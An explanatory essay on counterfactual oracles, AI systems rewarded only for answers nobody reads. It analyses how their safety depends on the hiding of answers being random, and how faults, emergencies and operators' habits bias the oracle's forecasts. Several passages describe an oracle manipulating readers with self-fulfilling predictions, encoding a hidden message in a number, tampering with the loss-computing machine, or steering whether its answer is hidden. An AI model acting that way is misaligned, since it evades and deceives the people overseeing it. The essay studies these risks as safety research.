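# Counterfactual oracles when the hiding of answers is not random

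## How an oracle can be rewarded only for answers nobody reads

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The hope is to get some use out of a very capable system while keeping its influence on the world small. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody sees its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents this design as a way to stop an oracle from steering its readers. A random event decides whether people see a given answer, and the safety argument depends on that event being random. In practice, whether an answer is seen may not be random, because power failures, emergencies and staff habits can also keep people from reading it.

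### Why accuracy is a risky thing to reward

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al., 2019) gives two examples. In the first, someone who wants to trade a share asks what its price will be in a week. Everyone who sees the answer trades differently because of it, and that alone may make the answer wrong. The second is a self-fulfilling prediction. A respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt within the week, and the company fails because investors and others with a stake in the business read the prediction and lose confidence.

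Human forecasts may already affect outcomes in a similar way. When the auditor of a listed US company doubts that it will survive the coming year, the company must disclose the auditor's warning, and lenders can respond by pulling credit or charging more for it. Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?*, used over 20,000 data points from US firms to try to separate the harm done by the warning from the auditor's inside knowledge. They estimated that the warning raised the risk of bankruptcy under all seven of their assumptions about how much auditors privately know, by a factor of about 1.5 to over 100. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on what one assumes auditors know, and its direction is partly built in, because the model ruled out the possibility that a warning could lower the risk.

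An oracle rewarded for accuracy gains from any effect it can foresee its answer having on the outcome. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes the true probability 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also be correct, though only precariously. Under squared error, the expected penalty for a correct probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8. The score therefore favours answers closer to certainty, whether they predict failure or success. If 0.99 also made itself true, its penalty would be only 0.0099, the lowest of the four.

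The more an oracle can put into an answer, the more self-fulfilling answers it has to choose from. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it words a prediction may well pick wording that brings the prediction about. Someone who asks about future dangers instead wants a warning that people heed and thereby falsify. Even a bare number can carry a message. In *Predicting perverse donors*, an AI forecasts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and turned into letters, the figure spells SUPERINT. The reader sees the message and builds a superintelligence, which supplies exactly that profit. The example is far-fetched, but it requires no malice. A system with a good enough model of its readers could find this answer just by searching for accurate ones.

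Armstrong and O'Rourke start from the worst case. They assume that the oracle has unlimited intelligence and that at least one possible output would lead people to release it, after which it would collect the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises reward will choose such an output.

### The design

Always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to manipulate people, but also its motive to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem by separating the occasions when the oracle influences people from those when it is rewarded.

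People ask the oracle about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and it answers with a number, o. A random draw then determines whether people will see the answer. Nearly always, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read o only after that, using it as they like. With a small probability, the system instead hides o from everyone. An automatic process stores o, waits three months, looks up the price in a source the designers chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close o was to that price. The episode then ends, and o stays hidden permanently.

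The erasure event, E, is the hiding of an answer, whatever the cause. The coin, C, is the deliberate random draw, and its rate is ε. Episodes in which E happens are called hidden episodes, and all others are called read episodes.

Everitt and colleagues check the logic with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from an agent's decision through the world to its reward. In a read episode the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads into it. In a hidden episode the reward depends on the state of the world, but no arrow runs from the answer to the world, because no one has seen the answer. So there is no episode in which the oracle can both change the world and gain from doing so.

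The design has three conditions. First, the oracle must care only about its reward in the current episode, as Armstrong stresses in *Contest* (2019), a post offering prizes for good questions to ask such a system. Otherwise it could influence its readers now to gain rewards later. Second, an automatic process must be able to score the answer. "Will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if, in hidden episodes, somebody tries the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. Third, after an answer is erased, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, since the first could anticipate that.

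### The reward formula and the best answer

"How close o came" needs a formula, and a careless choice encourages bad forecasts. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated a volatile asset and compared three forecasters over 100,000 days. A statistician knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true expected value each day. An optimist always reported 5, and a pessimist always reported 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error favours reports near the median, and the median of a lopsided quantity can lie far from its mean. The statistician had a much lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist.

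A proper scoring rule is a reward formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition, for forecasts that are whole probability distributions. A rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

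Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard family of such rules. Take any smooth, strictly convex function g, meaning a curve that bends upwards throughout, such as g(o) = o², and write g′ for its slope. The score is

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends picturing scoring rules in general on a graph. Here, a straight line touches the curve g at the reported value o, and the score is the height of that line at the value F that actually occurs.

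Suppose the oracle's expectation of F is m. The score is a straight-line function of F, so its expected value is the height at m of the line that touches g at o, namely g(o) + (m − o)g′(o). Because g bends upward, it lies above this line everywhere except at o. The expected score therefore never exceeds g(m), and equals it only when o = m. Calculus gives the same result, since the derivative of the expected score with respect to o is (m − o)g″(o), which is positive when the report is too low and negative when it is too high.

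With g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)². This is squared error with its sign reversed, plus a term F² that the oracle cannot affect as long as nobody reads its answer. If the answer could affect F, the same formula would reward the oracle for increasing F. Gneiting cites a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage that, under weak conditions, the only scores that reward reporting the mean are those built from a convex function in this way.

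The counterfactual oracle's reward is this score with a switch in front of it:

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it does not. To find the best answer, take the expected value of R. (Square brackets mark an expectation, so E[F] is the expected value of F, while E alone is still the erasure event.) Read episodes contribute nothing. Hidden episodes occur with probability ε and contribute the score, so

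E[R] = ε · ( g(o) + (E[F | E] − o)g′(o) ).

The expression in the large brackets is the earlier one with E[F | E] in place of m. The factor ε shrinks the expected reward without moving its peak, so the oracle does best by answering o = E[F | E], the expectation of F given that the answer stays hidden.

This derivation assumes that neither the probability of erasure nor the behaviour of F in hidden episodes depends on o. The coin is supposed to make the first assumption true, and Armstrong and O'Rourke base the second on the fact that an answer nobody reads cannot influence anything.

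The same method works for questions with a list of possible outcomes. The oracle names one outcome and a probability for it, and the rule scores the probability against 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. Whichever outcome it names, the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. If that probability is p, the expected score is g(p), so if g is increasing, the oracle also does best to name the outcome it thinks most likely.

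### What "given E" means

E[F | E] is a conditional expectation, the average of F over only the occasions on which the event E happened.

Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price in 1,000 comparable episodes and the coin hides ten of the answers. In the 990 episodes where the answer is read, nervous readers sell, and the price averages 80. In the ten hidden episodes, nobody reacts, and the price averages 100. The average over all 1,000 is 80.2, but the oracle's best answer is 100 because it is rewarded only in the hidden episodes. Strictly, the oracle also conditions on everything it can observe when it answers, including the question, so the relevant average is over hidden episodes in which it observes the same things.

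Conditioning on the answer being hidden selects the episodes where it was hidden, along with everything else that was true of them, regardless of what caused the hiding. Average rainfall is high on days when most people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas does not cause rain. Similarly, the average price in episodes where the answer happened to be hidden may differ from the price that would result from hiding the answer in an ordinary episode. The two agree in the share example because a coin picked the ten hidden episodes.

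### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its only input was the company's identity. In hidden episodes, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ranged from 0 to 25. In read episodes, investors and customers responded to the forecast, and the company made 70% of its hidden-episode profit plus 60% of the network's prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 with no forecast and the network predicted 6, it made 7.8.

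The network learned only from hidden episodes, since the others gave it no feedback. Its error fell to zero in hidden episodes but not in read ones. Once the network has learned the hidden profit v exactly, the profit in a read episode is 1.3v, so the forecast is too low by 0.3v. The squared error in read episodes must therefore settle at about 19, averaged over the 26 companies.

A network scored on read episodes would instead have learned to make forecasts that come true when people read them. Such a forecast must equal 0.7v plus 0.6 times itself, which makes it 1.75v. For the company with a hidden profit of 6, the network would forecast 10.5 and the company would earn 10.5. The network would have a perfect record, but its forecast would have raised the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle reports 6, which looks wrong in public because reading the forecast changes the profit.

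The experiment confirms that the formula produces the answer expected from the derivation. It does not test manipulation, because a network this small has no manipulative plans to give up. It also does not test the coin, because the hidden profit depends only on the company's number, so which episodes were hidden could not affect what the network learned about each company.

The design leaves a persistent error in read episodes, and people disagree about how much it matters. Armstrong concedes in *Contest* that the answer may mean nothing real to its readers, because it describes a world they do not live in. Heitzig objects more strongly that reading the answer falsifies its premise, so the answer describes the wrong world wherever the outcome depends on what readers believe. Armstrong's defence, in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), is that people can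 at least understand such an answer as what would have happened had they not seen it. A self-fulfilling answer, by contrast, is a solution to a loop, and nobody can say where that solution lies without a detailed grasp of how the world responds. He adds that the gap between a system's forecasts with and without erasure is a measure of how manipulative a prediction might be. The objection seems strongest for questions like the founder's, where the reaction to the answer is most of what she needs to know. It is weaker for warnings, because people deciding whether to act need a forecast of the damage if nobody does.

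### Hidden episodes as training data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar machine learning design in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. When an autonomous system needs human guidance, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps once in 100,000 flips. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults a person. Whatever the result, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. Christiano notes that, provided the predictor cannot tell how the coin will land, this is an ordinary conditional prediction of the kind any useful predictor must be able to make.

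Christiano later recast the idea as a way of choosing training data, which he called counterfactual oversight. Developers usually train a system on labelled examples and then deploy it, but the deployed system may meet cases unlike those examples. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes continuing to train during deployment, on a random subset of the cases the system handles, chosen only after the system has given its output. If the selection is "unpredictable to the learner", the learner can't notice any difference between the cases it trains on and the rest, so a learner that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others.

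Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes Armstrong's counterfactual oracle as a form of online supervised learning. Erasure means that the current episode has been selected for training, the automatic score is the training loss, and the true value of F is the label. Dai adds that the oracle's output must not influence the label, although the people or systems that produce the label may see the question. The oracle must also keep learning throughout its use so that it can adjust as the world changes.

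Dai acknowledged that training may still produce a system that pursues something other than a low loss in the current episode, and that a hostile party might one day gain control of the training signal. In the discussion below the post, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that a physical machine computes the loss, and a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with that machine. Dai had written that such tampering could not happen if the scoring was simple and secure, but he later added a note that he had changed his mind.

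Some recent work on disinterested predictors no longer uses an erasure event. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed body of data and never rewarding it for the effects of its deployed predictions.

### The assumption of pure chance

Designs that use erasure need it to be random, and each account includes this requirement in some form. Everitt and colleagues begin their procedure with a coin flip. Christiano asks for a selection the learner cannot predict. Armstrong requires that no information leaks, so that after erasure the outcome has the same probability whatever the oracle predicted.

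By itself, the reward formula leads the oracle to report the average of F over whichever episodes end up hidden, for whatever reason. Users want the unread outcome, Y0, which is the value F would take in their actual situation if nobody read the answer. The reported average, E[F | E], is sure to equal E[Y0] if the coin C is the only thing that ever hides an answer and the oracle can neither foresee nor influence how it falls, because hidden episodes are then a fair sample of all episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that erasure is pure chance when they describe the output as the expected value of F in a world where nobody saw the prediction.

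## What it means for erasure to be independent

When something besides a fair coin can hide an answer, such as a power cut or a nervous operator, we need to ask exactly what erasure has to be independent of. The design relies on four conditions, each of which can fail while the other three hold.

### The four conditions

Conditions 1 to 3 concern the probability of erasure, and condition 4 concerns the outcome. The probability of erasure could depend on the context x, the world state w and the answer o, so it is written P(E | x, w, o), or P(E | x, o) when averaged over the world states that are possible in that context.

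1. Given the context, erasure is unrelated to the world state. For a fixed context and answer, P(E | x, w, o) is the same for every w. This fails on its own if a power cut that the oracle cannot detect blanks the screen and also halts the factory whose output people are asking about.
2. The oracle cannot tell from the context whether erasure is coming. For a fixed answer, P(E | x, o) is the same for every x. This fails on its own if the coin hides half of all answers on Sundays and one in a hundred on other days, and the oracle can see the date.
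3. The answer does not affect whether erasure happens. In any given episode, E would turn out the same whatever the oracle answered. This fails on its own if the display rejects answers longer than a page and the system counts a rejected answer as erased.
4. Erasure changes the outcome only by leaving the answer unread. In every hidden episode, F equals the unread outcome Y0. This fails on its own if each erasure, though caused only by the coin, sets off an alarm, and managers who hear it postpone the product launch they were asking about.

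Condition 1 is slightly stricter than necessary. Erasure only needs to be unrelated to Y0, given the context. For example, a blown fuse in the server room can hide any number of forecasts of next year's wheat harvest without making them worse, because the fuse has no bearing on the harvest.

If a coin that nobody can foresee or influence is the only thing that decides erasure, then P(E | x, w, o) = ε, which guarantees conditions 1 to 3 but not condition 4. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes the same gap in experiments. In one of its examples, researchers encourage a random selection of students to study, hoping to learn how hours of study affect test scores. Randomisation makes the encouraged students comparable to the rest, but it cannot guarantee that encouragement affects scores only through hours of study, since a student might also gain confidence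 from the attention. Statisticians call this extra assumption the exclusion restriction, and condition 4 is its counterpart for erasure.

A fair coin does not guarantee condition 1 either if other things can hide answers. Dawid and Musio also describe a medical trial that randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, but some patients do not take what they were given. The assignment is random but the treatment taken is not, so comparing patients by the treatment they took may reflect differences between the patients. The coin is like the assignment, and erasure is like the treatment taken.

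### Drawing the design with erasure in it

A causal influence diagram has a decision node for what the agent chooses, a utility node for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow means that one variable can directly influence another, except that arrows into the decision node, usually dotted, are information links that show what the agent knows when it chooses. The assumptions lie mainly in the missing arrows, because an arrow only allows for an influence while a missing arrow rules one out. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule that a directed path should lead from one node to another if and only if an outside change to the first could affect the second.

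For an ordinary question-answering system, Everitt and colleagues draw an arrow from the answer to the later state of the world. The reward depends on the query, the answer and that later state. Their "world state" corresponds to the outcome F here, not to the background conditions W. For the counterfactual oracle, they draw two versions of this diagram. The version for read episodes ("read mode") omits the arrows into the reward, and the version for hidden episodes ("reward mode") omits the arrow from the answer to the world state. The coin determines which version applies.

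The coin is not a node in either diagram, so no arrow can lead to or from it. Neither diagram could show a power cut hiding an answer, or an answer causing its own erasure. Someone could check every arrow in both and find nothing wrong, because neither diagram represents the assumption that erasure is independent.

Modellers may leave some variables out of a diagram, but Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that a variable has to stay if the diagram could not account for a correlation between two others without it. In their example, a system learns from human feedback, and the diagram must include the person's preferences because they explain why one piece of feedback is correlated with another. For the same reason, the diagram must include the world state whenever a power cut can both hide an answer and change the outcome.

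One diagram can represent the whole design if it has a node for erasure and a node V for what people see, which is either the answer or a blank screen.

| Arrows | What they represent |
|---|---|
| X ⇢ o (information link) | The oracle bases its answer on the context |
| W → X, W → F, X → F | Background conditions affect what the oracle observes, and both affect the outcome |
| C → E | The coin can hide the answer |
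| o → V, E → V | People see the answer, or a blank screen if erasure happens |
| V → F | People act on what they see |
| o → R, F → R, E → R | The reward is I_E · S(F, o) |

Condition 1 means that there is no arrow from W to E, and condition 3 that there is none from o to E. Condition 4 means that there is no direct arrow from E to F, so erasure can affect the outcome only through V.

No single arrow corresponds to condition 2. The context could predict erasure because operators change the coin's rate on certain days (X → E), because the result of the draw leaks into the oracle's input (C → X), or because a storm that hides answers also shows up in the weather data the oracle receives (W → E and W → X). In each case the oracle can use the prediction only because of the information link from X to o, so condition 2 depends on what the oracle observes.

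Which condition the Sunday coin violates depends on whether the oracle can see the date. Suppose a shop's unread sales average 40 on Sundays and 100 on other days. Over 700 days, the coin hides about 50 Sunday answers and 6 others. An oracle that can see the date correctly answers 40 on Sundays and 100 on other days, but condition 2 fails because the oracle can also tell that a Sunday answer has an even chance of staying hidden. An oracle that cannot see the date has to give the same answer every day. Its best answer is the average over the 56 hidden days, about 46, while the average over all 700 days is about 91, so condition 1 fails.

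Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an observation incentive for a variable if seeing it before deciding would raise the agent's best expected reward. The diagram allows such an incentive for E, because E affects the reward directly. But with this reward formula, and when the other conditions hold, an oracle for which thinking takes no effort gains nothing from knowing in advance whether erasure will happen. If it learns that the answer will stay hidden, its best answer is the one it would have given anyway, and if it learns that people will read the answer, every answer earns zero. Advance knowledge would help an oracle that saves effort by answering carelessly when its answer can't affect its reward. It would also let an oracle with any other aim pursue that aim in read episodes without losing reward.

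### Why the oracle would always like to control erasure

Everitt and colleagues also ask which variables an agent would want to control. An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if being able to set it, in addition to making its usual decision, would raise the agent's best expected reward. A diagram allows for such an incentive if and only if a directed path leads from the variable to the reward after one deletes any information links that are useless to the agent.

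Their running example is a system that recommends how many calories someone should eat, using a step count from a fitness tracker. Its reward is the person's fitness. The system has an intervention incentive on physical activity, which improves fitness directly. It also has one on the tracker's firmware, because more accurate step counts lead to better recommendations. It has none on an estimate of walking distance calculated only from the step count, because the estimate adds no information beyond the step count the system already has.

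Erasure always meets this criterion. The reward is I_E · S(F, o), so an arrow leads directly from E to R, as it must in any system that scores only hidden answers. Suppose the oracle's best answer has an expected score of 50 and the coin hides one answer in a hundred. Its expected reward is 0.5. If the oracle could choose erasure every time, its expected reward would be 50. If the designers used plain negative squared error instead, and the expected score was −50, the oracle would gain by preventing erasure, since the reward is zero when the answer is read.

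This is harmless only while the answer has no path to erasure. Everitt and colleagues compare variables beyond an agent's reach to the strength of gravity, which people might like to change but cannot. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, criticize the criterion for counting things the agent cannot bring about. They note that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They define a narrower control incentive, which requires a directed path in the diagram from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, keep both ideas, calling the broad one "value of control" and the narrow one an "instrumental control incentive".

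By the narrow criterion, the oracle has no incentive to control erasure as long as condition 3 holds, because there is no path o → E → R. An arrow from o to E would create one. The display that rejects long answers adds that arrow, since the oracle can get its answer scored by writing more than a page.

The narrow criterion describes the intended design better, but the broad one is more useful as a warning, because a diagram may leave out influences that exist in the system. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves can make the Super Mario game environment run arbitrary code, which few people would have thought to include in a diagram of the game. An agent would use a variable that meets only the broad criterion if it ever found a way to reach it, and erasure is such a variable for a counterfactual oracle from the start.

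The combined diagram has its own drawback. It contains the path o → V → F → R, from the answer through its readers and the outcome to the reward, which looks like the incentive to manipulate people that the design is supposed to remove. No single episode in the intended design contains the whole path, but ordinary diagrams cannot show links that switch on and off. Everitt, Carey and colleagues list changing causal relationships among the things that are hard to express in such diagrams. Drawing one diagram for a read mode and another for a reward mode avoids the problem, which is a good reason to use two, but they leave out whatever does the switching.

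### Two different expectations

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues represent the counterfactual oracle differently, as a twin network. A twin network is two linked copies of a causal graph, one for the real world and one for a hypothetical world, with the same background conditions feeding both. People read the answer in the real copy, where it affects what happens, but nobody reads it in the hypothetical copy. The reward depends on how the oracle's answer compares with the outcome in the hypothetical copy, so the answer's effects in the real world cannot increase its reward.

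The target in this diagram is the outcome that would occur in the actual situation, with the same power supply and the same emergency, if nobody read the answer. The diagram has no coin and no erasure. In the notation used here, the best answer is E[Y0 | X], the average outcome if the answer went unread, over all episodes with the same context, including those where people read it. Designers cannot reward an oracle by comparing its answer with a hypothetical world. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point to the two-mode procedure as a concrete way to train such an oracle, but the best answer under that procedure is E[F | X, E], the average actual outcome over the hidden episodes with that context.

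In E[F | X, E], erasure is evidence, since a hidden answer may reveal something about the power supply, whereas in E[Y0 | X] it is an intervention, as if someone covered the screen and left everything else alone. Heitzig draws the same distinction for an oracle's reports, which a predictor can treat either as evidence about whatever produced them or as something set from outside. He notes that the choice matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. Likewise, the choice doesn't matter for erasure if its only cause is a coin flip, because the result of the flip gives no information about anything else.

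Conditions 1 and 4 are enough to make the two expectations equal:

E[F | X, E] = E[Y0 | X, E] (by condition 4)

E[Y0 | X, E] = E[Y0 | X] (by condition 1)

The first line holds because, under condition 4, the actual outcome in a hidden episode is the unread outcome. The second holds because, under condition 1, hidden episodes are a fair sample of all the episodes with that context. More exactly, if condition 4 holds and a context has both hidden and read episodes, the two expectations agree if and only if the average of Y0 is the same in the hidden episodes as in the read ones. The argument also needs erasure to be possible in the given context. If operators never allow erasure during an emergency and the oracle can see the emergency, then E[F | X, E] is an average over no episodes.

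Condition 1 again appears as a missing connection in a twin network. If erasure, E, is added to the real copy and power cuts cause some of the erasures, a path runs from E back to the power supply and forward to Y0 in the hypothetical copy. E and Y0 are then correlated unless the context already reveals the state of the power supply. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) uses the same test for biased samples in general. It treats the variable that decides which cases enter the sample as independent of the hypothetical outcome exactly when no open path connects them in the twin network.

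Conditions 2 and 3 play no part in the two equations. They bear on whether the oracle has reason to report E[F | X, E] in the first place. In context x, its expected reward for an answer o is

P(E | x, o) · ( g(o) + (E[F | x, E, o] − o)g′(o) ).

If the answer affects the probability of erasure, the first factor changes with o, and the answer with the highest expected reward is generally no longer the accurate one. If condition 2 fails, the first factor is larger in some contexts than in others. This doesn't change which answer is best in any context where erasure is possible, but where erasure is impossible, the whole expression is zero for every answer.

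The term E[F | x, E, o] in the formula conditions on the answer o. Armstrong and O'Rourke drop o because nobody reads a hidden answer. That inference is sound if either condition 1 or condition 3 holds along with condition 4, but not if both 1 and 3 fail. Suppose an answer stays hidden if the power fails or if it is longer than a page. A short answer then stays hidden only if the power fails, while a long one stays hidden either way. Among episodes with hidden answers, short answers are therefore associated with low factory output and long ones mostly with normal output, even though nobody has read any of them. An oracle that works this out has a different best forecast for each length of answer, and can choose whichever combination of length and forecast earns more reward.

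### What random erasure provides

Despite its name, a counterfactual oracle does not have to solve the hardest kind of counterfactual problem. Dawid and Musio distinguish questions about the effects of causes, such as whether a drug would help a patient who has not yet taken it, from questions about the causes of effects, such as whether the drug made a particular patient ill. They argue that only the second kind needs counterfactual concepts. Observable frequencies are not enough to answer such questions. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, point out that models with identical conditional probabilities can give different answers, so some knowledge of the underlying mechanisms is also needed.

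If the share price fell to 80 after people read a forecast, we could ask what the price would have been had they not read it. That is a question about the causes of an effect. The oracle's task is easier because it answers before anyone reads its answer, and it needs only the average result of leaving answers unread in situations that look like the present one. Random erasure is a randomised experiment that can supply that average.

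Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that plans inside a learned model of the world in which people always see a blank screen. The oracle therefore aims directly at what happens when its answer goes unread, and nobody has to hide any real answers. But the model has to predict how people react to blank screens, and the record it learns from contains no examples of this. Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a kind of exploration that fills this gap. As a partial substitute, he suggests learning from past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would.

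The value of erasures as data depends on condition 1, which the data cannot confirm. Testing it directly would mean comparing the outcomes of hidden episodes with the outcomes that read episodes would have had if nobody had read the answer, and nobody can observe the latter. Dawid and Musio say that such assumptions are generally untestable in practice. Condition 2 is easier to check, since designers could use a log of contexts and erasures to see whether one predicts the other. To judge condition 1, designers have to find out what causes erasures and whether any of those causes could also affect the outcome.

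## Erasure tied to faults, emergencies and habits

If a power failure can both hide an answer and change the outcome, power failures are over-represented among hidden episodes, and the oracle's best answer shifts towards what happens during a power failure. A short formula gives the size of the shift. It leaves out the context because it applies to episodes that look alike to the oracle, and it assumes that erasure changes the outcome only by leaving the answer unread.

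### The size of the shift

Write p for P(E), the share of episodes that are hidden. Since I_E is 1 only in hidden episodes, the average of Y0 · I_E over all episodes is p · E[Y0 | E]. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Therefore

Cov(Y0, I_E) = p · E[Y0 | E] − p · E[Y0],

and dividing by p gives

E[Y0 | E] − E[Y0] = Cov(Y0, I_E) / P(E).

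The left-hand side is the oracle's error. A covariance is also a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of I_E is √(p(1 − p)). So the error can also be written as

E[Y0 | E] − E[Y0] = ρ × √((1 − p)/p) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between the unread outcome and erasure, and σ is the standard deviation of the unread outcome.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the same identity for surveys. There, p is the share of the population that ends up in the sample, and ρ is the correlation between what people would answer and whether the sample includes them. The identity is plain algebra, so it holds for any sample whose recorded values are correct. Meng applies it to the 2016 US presidential election, where data from a large survey suggest a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting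 it. In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, the middle factor is √99, or about 10. The standard deviation of an evenly split yes-or-no question is 0.5, so the error is about 2.5 percentage points. A sample of that size, about 2.3 million responses, is therefore no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400.

The middle factor is a problem for counterfactual oracles because it grows as erasure becomes rarer, and designers want erasure to be rare so that people can read nearly every answer and so that they save money. The factor is 3 when one answer in ten is hidden, about 10 when one in a hundred is hidden, and 1,000 when one in a million is hidden. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* points out that labelling every case by hand is impractical when a system performs a task often, so developers might label only a small fraction.

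### An emergency in one episode in a thousand

Suppose people ask the oracle for a factory's output next week. If nobody reads the answer, output is 100 in a normal week and 40 in an emergency. Emergencies have probability 0.001. They strike after the oracle has answered but before anyone has looked, and they always hide the answer. In all other episodes, only the coin can hide it. If nobody ever read the answers, output would average 99.94.

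| Coin rate ε | Emergencies as a share of hidden episodes | Oracle's best answer | Error | Correlation ρ | √((1 − p)/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 99.4 | −0.5 | −0.09 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 94.5 | −5.4 | −0.30 | 9.5 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 70.0 | −30.0 | −0.71 | 22.3 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 40.1 | −59.9 | −1.00 | 31.6 |

A million episodes contain about 1,000 emergencies, all of them hidden. With a coin rate of 0.1, the coin also hides about 99,900 normal episodes, which far outnumber the emergencies. With a rate of one in a million, it hides about one normal episode. The covariance stays between −0.054 and −0.060 in every row, but the formula divides it by p, which shrinks as the coin rate falls. Deliberately erasing fewer answers therefore makes the forecast worse, although it looks like a harmless way to let people read more of them.

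The coin would have to hide about 5.6% of normal episodes to keep the answer within 1 of the truth, and about 37% to keep it within 0.1. Because every emergency is hidden, people only read answers about normal weeks, when the unread outcome is 100. For those answers, the error is slightly larger than the table shows.

A weak correlation between emergencies and erasure is not very reassuring. Meng notes that when the sampling rate or the outcome is extreme, the size of the correlation has a limit that may be far below 1, and warns against judging that size by intuition. Here the limit is the square root of the product of the odds of an emergency and the odds against erasure. Because emergencies always hide the answer, all four rows of the table are exactly at this limit, including the first, where the correlation is only −0.09.

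Bayes' rule gives the same results in a form that is easier to adapt:

odds of an emergency given E = odds of an emergency × P(E | emergency) / P(E | normal).

The last ratio in the table is 1/ε. If emergencies and normal weeks were equally likely to be hidden, the ratio would be 1 and the oracle would be right.

### Faults that stop the scoring

An emergency might instead disable the process that scores hidden answers, for example by destroying the stored answer or cutting off the source of the output figures. If it does this every time, and only the coin hides answers, then no answer earns a reward in an emergency, so the oracle does best to ignore emergencies. It forecasts an output of 100, which is only 0.06 too high. But if people ask how likely an emergency is, it answers 0. The coin's rate makes no difference, because an answer the coin hides during an emergency still goes unscored.

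One entrant in *Contest* noticed this problem in their own proposal, which was to ask a counterfactual oracle to predict the articles in a future newspaper or journal, partly to get early warning of disasters. The entrant noted that the oracle could not predict any disaster severe enough to disable the oracle itself or its feedback mechanism, so the forecasts might give people a false sense of security. When such disasters are rare, the error in the average can be small even if the oracle never warns of them.

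Many real faults would both hide the answer and prevent scoring, since a power cut that blanks the screens may also stop the scoring computer. The oracle's best answer depends only on episodes that are both hidden and scored, so P(E) in the formulas should be the probability of both. Suppose every emergency hides the answer, the coin's rate is 0.01, and scoring survives half of all emergencies. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then 50 instead of 100, and the oracle answers 97.1. If scoring survives only one emergency in a hundred, the ratio is 1, the two biases cancel, and the oracle gives the correct 99.94. Making the scoring system fully reliable would then lower the forecast to 94.5.

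### Operators' habits

People can bias the sample without any equipment failing. Suppose emergencies no longer hide answers or stop the scoring, but the operators have information the oracle lacks, perhaps from phone calls with the factory. This information worries them in 5% of episodes, which include 80% of the emergencies. When worried, they override the coin and read the answer, because they might need the advice. Only 0.02% of the hidden episodes are then emergencies, so the oracle estimates the chance of an emergency at about a fifth of its true value.

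Other operators might fear that a frightening forecast would cause panic, and allow erasure only when they are worried. Emergencies then make up 1.6% of hidden episodes, 16 times their true frequency, and the output forecast falls to 99.0. In both cases the bias is the same at any coin rate, because the coin chooses at random only among the episodes where operators allow erasure, and those episodes are not typical.

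Habits based on the question have a different effect, because the oracle can see the question. If operators allow erasure only for routine questions, the hidden episodes are still a fair sample of routine questions, and the oracle answers those correctly. For alarming questions, no answer can earn a reward, so a trained network would have to extrapolate from routine cases. If operators allow erasure only for alarming questions, the routine ones get no feedback. The first habit is more dangerous and also seems more likely, since operators would least like to lose the answers to alarming questions.

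### Why accuracy in hidden episodes cannot reveal the error

With a coin rate of 0.01 and emergencies that always hide the answer, the oracle forecasts 94.5 every time, which is the average output in hidden episodes. An auditor who checked the scores would find no bias, and no other fixed answer would have scored better.

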